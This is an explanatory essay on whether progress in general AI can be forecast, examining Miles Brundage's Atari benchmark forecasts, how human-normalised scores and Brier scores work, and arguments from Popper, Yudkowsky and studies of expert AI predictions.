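# Whether progress in general AI is predictable: what benchmarks of many games show

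## The dispute, and how scores on many games are measured

Forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means stating in advance what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible for general AI, meaning systems that can learn and carry out many different kinds of task, not just the one they were built for. In January 2017 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage disputed the claim, which he said was often heard, that progress in general AI is "nonexistent or impossible to predict". In his blog post *My AI Forecasts*, he wrote that general game playing was one of the better available measures of cross-domain learning and control, "though still partial", and that progress on it had been "fairly steady over time".

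He used "general game playing" to mean the results of running one AI method on several dozen old Atari video games. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems, and the Atari collection is a multi-game benchmark because it scores one method on many games. "Cross-domain learning and control" means learning to act well in many different tasks with one general method.

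The view he was answering contains two separate claims. One is that there is no progress to predict, and the other is that progress is real but comes in jumps nobody can foresee. A steady rise in game scores is evidence against both, provided that the scores measure something general and that later scores continue the trend fitted to earlier ones.

### Four things one might forecast

Forecasting AI progress can mean predicting any of at least four things: the best score reported on a named benchmark by next year; the date of a named milestone, such as the first time a program beats a professional at a given game; the method that will bring the advance; or the date of general AI.

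*Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) grades Brundage's own forecasts for that year, which include all four kinds. The best median Atari score fell within the range he had given, but his milestone forecast failed. He had expected a program to play Montezuma's Revenge, one hard game from the same collection, well above human level by the end of the year, and none did so reliably. A summary of 57 games can rise through many different improvements, but Montezuma's Revenge gives out points so rarely that a learning program has almost nothing to learn from until somebody solves the problem of exploration. A trend line doesn't show when that will happen.

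He had named two techniques from 2016, progressive neural networks and elastic weight consolidation, as likely parts of an impressive result in transfer learning (using what a system has learned on one task to do another), but no such result came. His forecast of the Atari score didn't depend on an opinion about methods, because he read the range off a graph. Ape-X, the system whose score fell within that range, appeared only late in the year.

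He gave a 95% chance that general AI would not arrive in 2017, a forecast he later called a "freebie". That forecast doesn't help predict when it will arrive, and attempts to name a date have been much less stable than the Atari scores. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), experts surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming humans at every task. It reports a median forecast of 2047 from the most recent large survey, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. The later survey's forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after its forecast for high-level machine intelligence, although the two sound like nearly the same event. Sarma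 and colleagues note that even under one definition, changing the wording of the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

Brundage (2015) had already objected in *Modeling Progress in AI* that forecasters focused on when "human-level AI" would arrive, although machines far exceeded people at some tasks and important effects, such as unemployment, might come well before it. He also cited findings from other technologies that short-term forecasts generally do better than long-term ones, and quantitative forecasts better than qualitative ones. A forecast of next year's benchmark score is both short-term and quantitative, so its success is roughly what one should expect and lends only limited support to a forecast about something distant and loosely defined.

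### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Atari scores come from the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets AI agents play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. An AI agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built the software on an existing emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware on a modern computer (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012).

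At each step the agent normally receives the current screen, a grid 160 pixels wide and 210 high in which every pixel has one of 128 colours. It then chooses one of 18 actions, which combine the joystick's nine positions (three on each of two axes) with pressing or not pressing the single button. The reward is usually the change in the game's score since the previous frame. Nobody tells the agent what the shapes on the screen represent, such as a submarine or a fish. The console draws 60 frames a second. In their experiments, Bellemare and colleagues had the agents act on every fifth frame and stopped any game still running after five minutes of play.

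They wanted many games because a general method that does well on a handful of problems may owe its success to adjustments its designers made for those problems. They thought a fair test needs tasks that are varied enough to justify claims of generality, interesting enough to resemble situations that arise in practice, and made by an independent party, so that the experimenter's biases do not shape them. Atari games do well on independence because companies made them for people to play. There are more than 500, in genres from shooters to puzzles and sports. In the AI competitions of the time, by contrast, researchers supplied most of the problems, which tended to reflect what researchers were already working on.

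Having many games also lets researchers hold some back for testing. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games, then tested them on fifty others chosen more or less at random. Their DISCO method, which tries to pick out the objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games but far worse on the other fifty.

### From raw points to a human-normalised score

A raw Atari score means little outside its own game. In the table of reference scores for the usual test set of 57 games in *Atari-5* (2022), the human player averages 47,388.7 points in Asteroids and 12.1 in Boxing, so an average of raw points would hardly register Boxing at all. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give the conversion that became standard, the human-normalised score:

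100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the agent's average score in one game, "random" is the average score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is a professional games tester's average score. Random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%. An agent scores above 100% if it plays better than the tester, and below zero if it plays worse than random. Three invented games show the arithmetic.

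| Game | Random | Human | Agent | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,100 | 900 | 80% |
| B | 0 | 50 | 60 | 120% |
| C | 200 | 700 | 1,000 | 160% |

In game A, the agent scores 800 points more than random play and the human scores 1,000 more, so the agent gets 80%. The mean of the three percentages is 120%, and so is the median (the middle value). Suppose the agent then finds a way to collect the same bonus over and over in game C, and finishes with 20,200 points. Its score in that game becomes 100 × 20,000 / 500, or 4,000%. The mean rises to 1,400% and the median stays at 120%, although nothing has changed in games A and B.

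This happens with real games too. Bellemare and colleagues scaled their scores against a set of crude fixed strategies instead of a human, and one of their five methods had by far the highest mean. Its whole lead came from one game, Zaxxon, where it scored 3,365 points and the best crude strategy scored 2. Brundage preferred the median for the same reason.

The median can also mislead. With 57 games, it is the score of the game in 29th place, so an agent could play the 28 games below that one no better than at random and keep the same median. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) points out that researchers can also manipulate the median by adjusting an algorithm for the games near the middle, obtaining a high median alongside a poor mean.

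A percentage point also represents different amounts of skill in different games. In Double Dunk, random play averages −18.55 and the human reference is −16.4, so one extra game point adds about 47 percentage points. In Alien, it adds about a seventieth of a percentage point. Bellemare and colleagues had reservations about human references in general, because people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring knowledge that an agent lacks, such as how a ball bounces off a wall in Breakout. But keeping the same reference values allows results from years apart to be compared on one graph, as long as the test conditions were also alike. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), for example, still uses the random and human values published in 2015.

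### Three ways to train and test an agent

A median of 150% can describe very different achievements, depending on what the agent had met before the test.

Most Atari researchers take one learning algorithm and train it afresh on each game. The deep Q-network (DQN) that Kumaran and Hassabis describe used the same network design and settings on all 49 of its games, but it was trained separately on each one, and the version that had learned Boxing was no use at Breakout. Brundage's figures come from this set-up. He wrote in his 2018 review that the score belongs to "a single untrained system which is copied and then individually trained" on the various games. Only the learning method carries over from one game to the next, not what the system learned. The scores are still some evidence about generality, because a method that needs no human adjustment for each new game is a better method. The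 2012 experiments also trained agents separately on each of their fifty held-back games. Those games were new to the designers, but each learning agent practised a game for 5,000 episodes before being tested on it.

It is harder to train one agent on all the games together. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) write of separate training, in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, that "the learning algorithm is general, but each solution is not". Their own agent played all 57 games with a single set of weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and had to identify each game from the screen. Differences in reward scale are also a problem in this kind of training, because games with large or frequent rewards dominate the training signal and the network learns less from the others. PopArt keeps rescaling the signal from each game so that all of them influence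 training about equally. This raised the median score to about 110%, from about 60% for the best earlier agent trained on all the games together. Separately trained agents had by then passed 400%, so a graph that mixed the two kinds of result would show a large drop even though multi-game training had improved.

The most demanding benchmarks, such as ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), test an agent on games it has never seen. Each game shows a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and allows a handful of actions, with no instructions or stated goal, so the player must work out what counts as winning. The organisers publish 25 of the games and withhold 110, according to *Schema* (2026). The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players, so 100% does not mean the same thing as 100% on Atari. In March 2026 the leading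 AI systems scored below 1%. Later scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses the provider's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Extending a trend and grading a forecast

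Brundage forecast scores by extrapolation, which means fitting a line or curve to past scores and extending it into the future. If the best median is 100% one year and 150% the next, a straight line gives 200% for the third year, while an exponential curve, which repeats the growth factor of 1.5, gives 225%. The gap soon widens, and by the fourth year the line gives 250% and the curve about 338%. In 2016 Brundage fitted both a line and an exponential curve to the Atari data and expected the next scores to fall between them.

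The Brier score is the usual way to grade forecasts that come with probabilities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25.

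The rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they believed. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the chance of rain is 70%. Saying so brings an expected score of 0.21, and feigning certainty brings 0.30, which is worse. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice as large.)

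His example also shows that the score to beat can be lower than 0.25. It rained on three of the ten occasions in his sample. A forecaster who knew only that frequency could have said 30% every time and scored 0.21 on the modern scale; the actual forecasts scored about 0.10. How good a Brier score is therefore depends on how uncertain the events were. Weather bureaus can judge that from long records, but Brundage conceded when he graded his own forecasts that nobody yet had such records for AI.

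## The case that progress in general AI cannot be forecast

Several writers have argued that gathering more records over time would not be enough to make progress in general AI predictable, either because new knowledge is unpredictable by its nature or because nobody can say what counts as progress towards general AI. Few of them had benchmark scores in mind. An argument that nobody can predict when general AI will arrive or which method will produce it may not apply to forecasts of next year's best score or the date of a particular milestone.

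### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The most general argument comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories that claim to have found laws of history, he said he had shown on purely logical grounds that nobody can predict history's future course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the steps:

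1. The growth of human knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can make predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism, Popper's name for the search for such a theory, has a mistaken aim.

The argument depends on the second step. Popper defends it informally by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state next year's theory today, with good grounds for believing it, would already have the theory. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population trends and the farming of his day, and could not allow for what people would later learn about producing food.

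Popper accepted that this was not a proof. He published a formal one in 1982, and the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his summary that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The idea is roughly that a machine trying to calculate its own later output must do all the work of producing that output, so the prediction is never ready before the output is. Popper credited the technique to Alan Turing.

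Critics of AI forecasting have adopted Popper's argument. *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments …*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it against *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of a rapid advance to superhuman AI. The post's author holds that forecasting the creation of knowledge is "impossible in principle", however mathematical the forecast looks. AI is hard to exempt from this argument. Popper allowed that some social predictions are possible, but only to the extent that the growth of knowledge does not affect them, and progress in AI consists largely of people learning how to build better AI.

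One objection is that the second step may be true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows any of it now. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares this to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The author still expects plenty of unforeseen discoveries, but as a bet based on past experience. Logic alone doesn't settle how much people can foresee, and sometimes they foresee the outline of an invention, as some people did at the start of the twentieth century when they predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

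A more direct reply for benchmark scores is that one can predict the rate of improvement without predicting the inventions behind it, such as better learning algorithms. An insurer can likewise estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2012) tested six proposed laws of technological improvement on 62 technologies by checking how well each would have predicted later costs from earlier data. The two most accurate laws use no information about what engineers will invent. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles, did best, and Moore's law, here a steady exponential fall in cost over time, was a close second.

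Popper also answered this by distinguishing trends from laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he accepted that trends exist and can be useful to watch, but pointed out that a trend may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system repeats itself and almost nothing from outside disturbs it. Neither is true of AI research, so a forecast of next year's score depends on unstated assumptions, such as that researchers will keep working on the benchmark and that their computers will keep getting faster. These assumptions are fairly safe over one year but not over thirty. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, a blog post that uses Popper against long-range AI forecasts, also allows for short-range extrapolation. It objects only to extending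 trends arbitrarily far, as a parent would by expecting a child who is two feet tall at two to be fifty feet tall at fifty.

How predictable progress is also depends on whether it comes from many small steps or from one large one. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, separate "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from "insight", which takes an unexpected idea. People predict grind fairly well. On their account, Moore's law is regular because it averages the efforts of so many engineers. Their example of insight is solving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven when they wrote. They remark that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such a problem.

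A score averaged over dozens of games can rise steadily, as it would from routine work, even if each improvement required some insight. Popper's argument that we cannot predict the future growth of knowledge is much stronger against forecasts of which methods will succeed than against forecasts of scores. Brundage's failed forecast about transfer learning was a forecast of method, though the two techniques he named already existed. The argument also counts against predicting a date for any milestone, including general AI, that depends on one missing idea.

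### Yudkowsky on what insiders fail to see

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues from history instead. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) collects cases in which the people closest to an invention misjudged how near it was. By his account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Ernest Rutherford dismissed net energy from atomic fission as "moonshine" in 1933. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw the first one three years later.

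Wright misjudged a date, while Fermi and Rutherford were wrong about whether something could work at all. None of them was predicting the next value in a series of measurements. Yudkowsky also chose these cases because the predictions failed, so they can't show how often insiders are wrong. He grants that people who called flight decades away were sometimes right, but argues that an inventor who doesn't see how to do something feels much the same two years before somebody does it as fifty years before. If so, an expert's confidence that general AI is far off is weak evidence about when it will come.

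Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect this in AI. The date of an advance depends on what the best-informed group knows, and most experts are not in that group. Experts also judge difficulty by the tools they have, and the tools keep improving. He asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five. He uses this answer to argue against people who think general AI is distant, but it is also a rough estimate of a rate of progress, which a forecaster could extrapolate.

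One of his examples does involve a score. At a conference he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that general AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other named a high score on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. (In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy.) Systems had recently scored between 50 and 60%, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90%. A breakthrough came within months but fell short of 80%, so the forecast had not been proved wrong when Yudkowsky wrote, with a year left.

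Yudkowsky puts more weight on the panel's silence, which he takes as a sign of how little they felt able to rule out. That seems fair about their confidence over the next few decades. But the one numerical forecast was holding up, though its margin was generous. Yudkowsky himself says only that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible "beyond a one- or two-year horizon", and Brundage's forecasts were for one year ahead, within that range.

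"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" also claims that no agreed signal will come before general AI does. In a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm, though weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, works mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so that nobody looks foolish for leaving.

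Yudkowsky expects nothing comparable for general AI, because people can always respond to an achievement by saying that the task was easier than they had thought. That was a reasonable response when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, since its techniques were hard to use for anything else. The Go program AlphaGo seemed to him to use more general methods, but nobody has observed other civilizations developing AI, so there is no data on how many years usually pass between mastering Go and building general AI.

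Even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores would not show how far away general AI is. Someone who knew next year's median Atari score exactly would still not know which score, if any, comes ten years before general AI.

### Sixty years of predicted dates

Yudkowsky's cases are anecdotes, but Armstrong and Sotala had a larger sample. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

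To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if it gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. He counted a survey of experts as one prediction and used the median answer. He used dates for partial or superintelligent AI without adjustment. He also labelled each prediction as expert or non-expert.

The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years off suits the predictor, because it is near enough to make current work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check it during the predictor's career. The data did not support a rival theory,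 that people expect AI just in time to save them from their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

The cluster is modest, with a third of the predictions in one ten-year band, and Armstrong and Sotala call it only weak evidence of a habit among experts. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012. The study therefore shows directly that experts disagreed, but only indirectly that most of them were wrong, since dates fifty years apart cannot all be right. The sample may also lean towards early dates, because people who expect nothing for a century have less reason to publish a prediction. The data also contained duplicates, survey summaries and repeat predictions that one person had made within ten years, which AI Impacts removed for its own version, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

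The study is most useful for judging Brundage where it explains why experts should be bad at predicting when general AI will arrive. Drawing on psychological research, Armstrong and Sotala report that expert judgement tends to be good when the task repeats, when the expert can break it into parts and analyse it objectively, and above all when the expert soon finds out whether the answer was right. Someone predicting next year's best Atari score has nearly all of these advantages and can try again the year after, whereas someone predicting human-level AI for 2040 has almost none. Armstrong and Sotala add that simple models often do better than experts where experts do badly, which is an argument for forecasting from a graph. Their results count heavily against dates for general AI that rest on expert opinion alone, and give some reason to expect short-term score forecasts to do better.

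### The missing unit

Extrapolation requires repeated measurements of some quantity, and there is no agreed quantity to measure for general AI. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of experts what research on AI forecasting should tackle first. They write that no metrics exist for progress towards targets such as high-level machine intelligence, and suspect that most past forecasts did badly because of this vagueness. Intelligence is hard to define and measure even in people, and psychologists' methods for people do not carry over to machines.

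A definition of general AI such as "machines outperform humans at every task" describes an end point but doesn't provide a way to measure how far away it is. One could count the share of tasks at which machines already outperform humans, but someone would have to choose the tasks and decide whether folding laundry counts as much as proving theorems. Different choices would produce different progress curves. Armstrong faced a version of this problem when he had to plot predictions of partial AI and of superintelligence on the same graph.

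Chess shows how much a unit of measurement helps forecasting. Players and programs both have Elo ratings, which depend on their results against rated opponents. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig correctly predicted in the first edition of their AI textbook, in 1995, that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. Russell and Norvig had plotted the rating of the best chess program from 1965 onwards and extended the line. Brundage also forecast a milestone, for Montezuma's Revenge, and was wrong. Russell and Norvig could extrapolate to their milestone because it was a point on a scale with thirty years of data.

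A sceptic can use the chess example to argue against forecasting general AI, however. Elo ratings measured only chess, and Deep Blue could not play any other game. Perhaps people can forecast only narrow abilities, because those are the only ones they can measure. Benchmarks of dozens of games try to address this problem by producing a measurable score that also has some claim to generality. A sceptic can accept that people can forecast this score but doubt that it measures general ability. If it doesn't, a correct forecast of the score is not a forecast of progress in general AI.

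### The claim that progress had stalled

The arguments above are consistent with AI becoming more general. Brundage also set out to answer a blunter view, that there was no such progress to forecast. ARC Prize, which organises the ARC-AGI tests, later made a prominent statement of this kind. When it announced the winners of a competition in December 2024, it wrote that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) "had stalled" by the time the contest opened that June, but was "no longer stalled" (ARC Prize, 2024).

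ARC Prize believed that AI methods had stalled. It wrote that every notable AI system was a large language model built purely by deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), and that most people expected more data and larger networks to be enough to reach general AI. ARC Prize thought new ideas were necessary, and that they arrived in July 2024, when Google DeepMind published AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical statements, and in September, when OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model. In its view, both went beyond pure deep learning by adding a form of search through possible programs.

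This diagnosis depends on a theory of what general AI requires. Someone who expected larger language models to be enough could have seen steady progress in the same systems. Scores can also keep rising for years while researchers refine a single approach, so a stall in method may not show up on a benchmark. The organisers' word "stalled" also gave little guidance about the following months. During the 2024 competition, the best score on their own puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%.

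If "no progress" instead means flat scores, it is itself a forecast that next year's best score will be about the same as this year's. Unlike Popper's and Yudkowsky's arguments, this claim can be refuted by a few years of benchmark results, and Brundage thought the Atari results had already refuted it.

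## The case from Atari: a steady trend and the forecasts made from it

Brundage made his case in a few sentences of the January 2017 post. Step by step, it runs:

1. The best score that a single method earns on a varied set of games partly measures cross-domain learning and control.
2. On the Atari games, that score had risen fairly steadily.
3. In spring 2016 he extended the rise to the end of the year by simple means, and the forecast came out about right.
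4. So people can forecast progress on at least one partial measure of generality, at least in the short term.

Brundage's conclusion is modest, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim as sweeping as the one he was answering. His argument doesn't show when general AI will arrive or that other benchmarks will be as predictable. He expected Atari scores to flatten eventually because testers stop each game after a fixed time, but he thought forecasters could then switch to another measure, such as how fast an agent learns.

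Anyone can check the steady rise in scores and the success of the forecast against the published results. Whether game scores measure cross-domain learning at all is a separate dispute.

### The case for measuring progress

Brundage had argued for this kind of forecast before he made one. People who debate AI and jobs, or machines that improve themselves, rely on assumptions about how fast AI advances, but Brundage complained in *Modeling Progress in AI* that they seldom state them clearly enough to test. Research on evaluating AI didn't solve this problem, because tests measure how good a system is today and a forecaster needs to know how scores change with time or effort. He wanted a model that included hardware, training data, research effort and the help a system gets from people.

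Faster hardware can improve scores by letting the same algorithm train a larger network on more data, and better software can spread the work over many machines. Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments each month, so they find better algorithms sooner. Brundage cited a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which found that better algorithms had contributed about 50% to 100% as much as hardware in several fields.

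The more people adjust a system to a task, the less progress its score shows. For these reasons he wanted forecasters to speak of "states of the art" in the plural. The best score on an ordinary computer, for example, is a different quantity from the best score on the world's largest cluster.

Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, applied the same rules to DeepMind's Go program, which had recently beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), far more computing power than any earlier Go program. By his reading of DeepMind's data, AlphaGo would have rated only slightly above the best earlier programs if it had run on 48 processors and one GPU. He concluded that the victory was a somewhat smaller advance than it looked.

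The same essay gives an earlier example of a fairly successful extrapolation. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the strength of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counted as one year off. Some specialists had thought it was a decade away. But progress slowed in the meantime, and Brundage admitted that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date had he redone the calculation in 2015.

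### The forecast for 2016

The Atari record that spring did look steady. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) lists median scores over 57 games for DQN and its successors. DQN had a median of 79%. Correcting its overestimates of the value of its actions raised the median to 118%. Replaying surprising experiences more often during training raised the corrected agent's median to 124%. Using a network that separately estimates how good a situation is and how much each action matters raised it to 151% instead, and combining the two changes raised it to 172%. All five agents scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

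This is a short series. It covers little more than a year, and every agent in it came from DeepMind.

In May 2016, Brundage forecast that the best median "in the no-op condition" would be around 190 to 250% by the end of the year, based on the line and the exponential curve he had drawn in April. In this condition, the agent starts each test game by doing nothing for a random number of moves, up to 30. Without this variation, an agent could do well by memorising a sequence of button presses, because an Atari game starts from the same position every time and responds identically to the same moves. Human starts are a harder test, in which the agent takes over from positions that a human expert reached.

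He labelled the forecast a "Sidenote" on Twitter and said a serious version would have error bars. When he reviewed it in January 2017, results from two new DeepMind papers were roughly at the bottom and top of his range, and he judged that the forecast "seems to have been about right".

A year later Brundage gave different figures for the 2016 record, about 150%, or about 250% with settings tuned for each game. The lower figure is well outside his range and the higher one is at its edge.

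The higher figure is from UNREAL, an agent trained on extra goals, such as changing what is on the screen, so that it can still learn when points are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) reported a median of 250% after trying 50 random combinations of settings on every game. By Brundage's own principle about human help, that score shows less progress than the same score achieved with one combination for all games. The score may also come from a different test condition than the one he named, because *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) lists UNREAL's median as 250% from human starts and 331% from no-op starts.

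The figure of about 150% may come from *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016), which reports a median of 145.6% for its agent, PGQL, with identical settings for every game. Brundage quoted PGQL's mean of 877.2% in January 2017. But PGQL's median was never the record, because Wang and colleagues' agent had already reached 172%. Brundage probably knew that result when he made the forecast, because his March 2016 essay put the mean Atari score at around 600%, close to the 592% mean of Wang and colleagues' agent.

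ACER, the agent from *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (2016), is a better candidate for the bottom of his range. It also used fixed settings for all 57 games, and *The Reactor* (2017) gives ACER's best median score from no-op starts as 1.9 times the human reference, or about 190%.

| Agent | Median | Settings | Against the forecast of 190–250% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGQL | 146% | same for all games | below |
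| Agent of Wang and colleagues | 172% | same for all games | below |
| ACER | about 190% | same for all games | at the bottom edge |
| UNREAL, as first reported | 250% | tuned for each game | at the top edge |
| UNREAL, from no-op starts | 331% | tuned for each game | above |

The forecast was either just right or somewhat too high for programs that used one set of settings for all games, and either just right or much too low if tuning was allowed. It can be compared with a forecast of no change from 172%. If ACER held the record at the end of 2016, the no-change forecast was 18 points too low and the middle of Brundage's range, 220%, was 30 points too high. If UNREAL's 250% was the record, the no-change forecast was 78 points too low and the middle of the range was 30 points too low. The forecast based on the trend was therefore more accurate than assuming no progress only if tuned scores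 count.

Small gaps between medians mean little. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) reports a median of 164% for the 2017 agent C51 in its own run, while Horgan and colleagues list 178%. That 14-point difference is nearly as large as the 18-point gap between 172% and 190%.

In April 2016 Brundage also drew a line and an exponential curve for the mean, but made no forecast from them. Such a forecast would have been too low, because the mean rose faster than the exponential curve. He said so in January 2017, and took it as a reason to attach error bars to future forecasts, calculated from how much rates of progress have varied in the past.

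The 2016 forecast was roughly right about how much scores would rise. But it is a single, loosely specified forecast, and its success depends on which agent is chosen, so it is weak evidence that simply extending the trend works. The forecasts for 2017 are a better test because Brundage wrote them down together, with probabilities, and graded all that had come due.

### The forecasts for 2017

For the median, he again extended the graph by eye. He gave an 80% chance that the best score at the end of 2017 would be between 300 and 500%, a range meant to cover both steady growth and moderate exponential growth. He gave a 60% chance that it would be between 400 and 500%. For the mean, he gave a 60% chance to a very wide range, 1,500 to 4,000%.

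The table lists the eleven forecasts that Brundage graded and meant to count, with the squared error of each. In a twelfth forecast, which was not yet due, Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional at the strategy game StarCraft by the end of 2018.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | true | 0.04 |
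| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | true | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | true | 0.16 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | true | 0.0025 |
| Over 120% on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | false | 0.49 |
| Mean and median over 120% in Labyrinth | 60% | true | 0.16 |
| "Really impressive" transfer learning | 70% | false | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | false | 0.36 |
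| No human defeats AlphaGo | 90% | true | 0.01 |
| A top-three StarCraft bot uses deep learning | 60% | false | 0.36 |
| An agent matches A3C's Atari score with 5% of its data | 70% | true | 0.09 |

Labyrinth is also a multi-game benchmark, made up of first-person, three-dimensional tasks such as finding the way through a maze. In 2016, UNREAL reached a median of 92% and a mean of 87% on it. By Brundage's calculation, the best agent a year later had a median of 133.5% and a mean of 165% on the same thirteen tasks. He had not fitted a trend to Labyrinth and knew it less well than Atari.

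One of the four misses was on Montezuma's Revenge. One run of a 2016 system had scored well above 120%, but other runs had not, and Brundage decided not to count a lucky run. Another miss was on transfer learning, where he had said that papers in *Science* or *Nature*, conference keynotes, or agreement among seven of ten experts would be enough to confirm the forecast. He asked the researcher Sebastian Ruder, who saw significant progress but no single achievement that most experts would pick out, and suggested grading the forecast as a failure.

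The forecast that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" meant that machines would beat people on about seven of ten speech benchmarks chosen by experts. Brundage didn't consult any experts when he graded it. He marked it false because the best systems still struggled with noise, accents and several people talking at once. The StarCraft forecast was the closest miss. A bot that used deep learning came fourth in the annual competition, and he had predicted third or better.

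One of the successful forecasts was almost as close. Brundage expected some agent to match the score of A3C, a 2016 agent that learned quickly on ordinary processors, with 5% of the data. He consulted Marc Bellemare, who had led the work on the Arcade Learning Environment, but neither could find a clear statement of how much data A3C had used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames, which meant that the best new agent had needed 7 or 8% as much data and the forecast was false. After comparing graphs from different papers, he estimated about a billion frames and changed his answer to true.

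### Ape-X, Rainbow and the price of a score

The results of two agents, Rainbow and Ape-X, determine whether the forecasts for the median came true. Rainbow, published in October 2017, combined six separate improvements to DQN. It reached a median of 223% with the same settings for all 57 games, after about ten days of training per game on one GPU. Brundage thought it might have reached 300% with a longer run or a few more additions, but nobody had shown that. Ape-X reached 434%, which met both of his forecasts.

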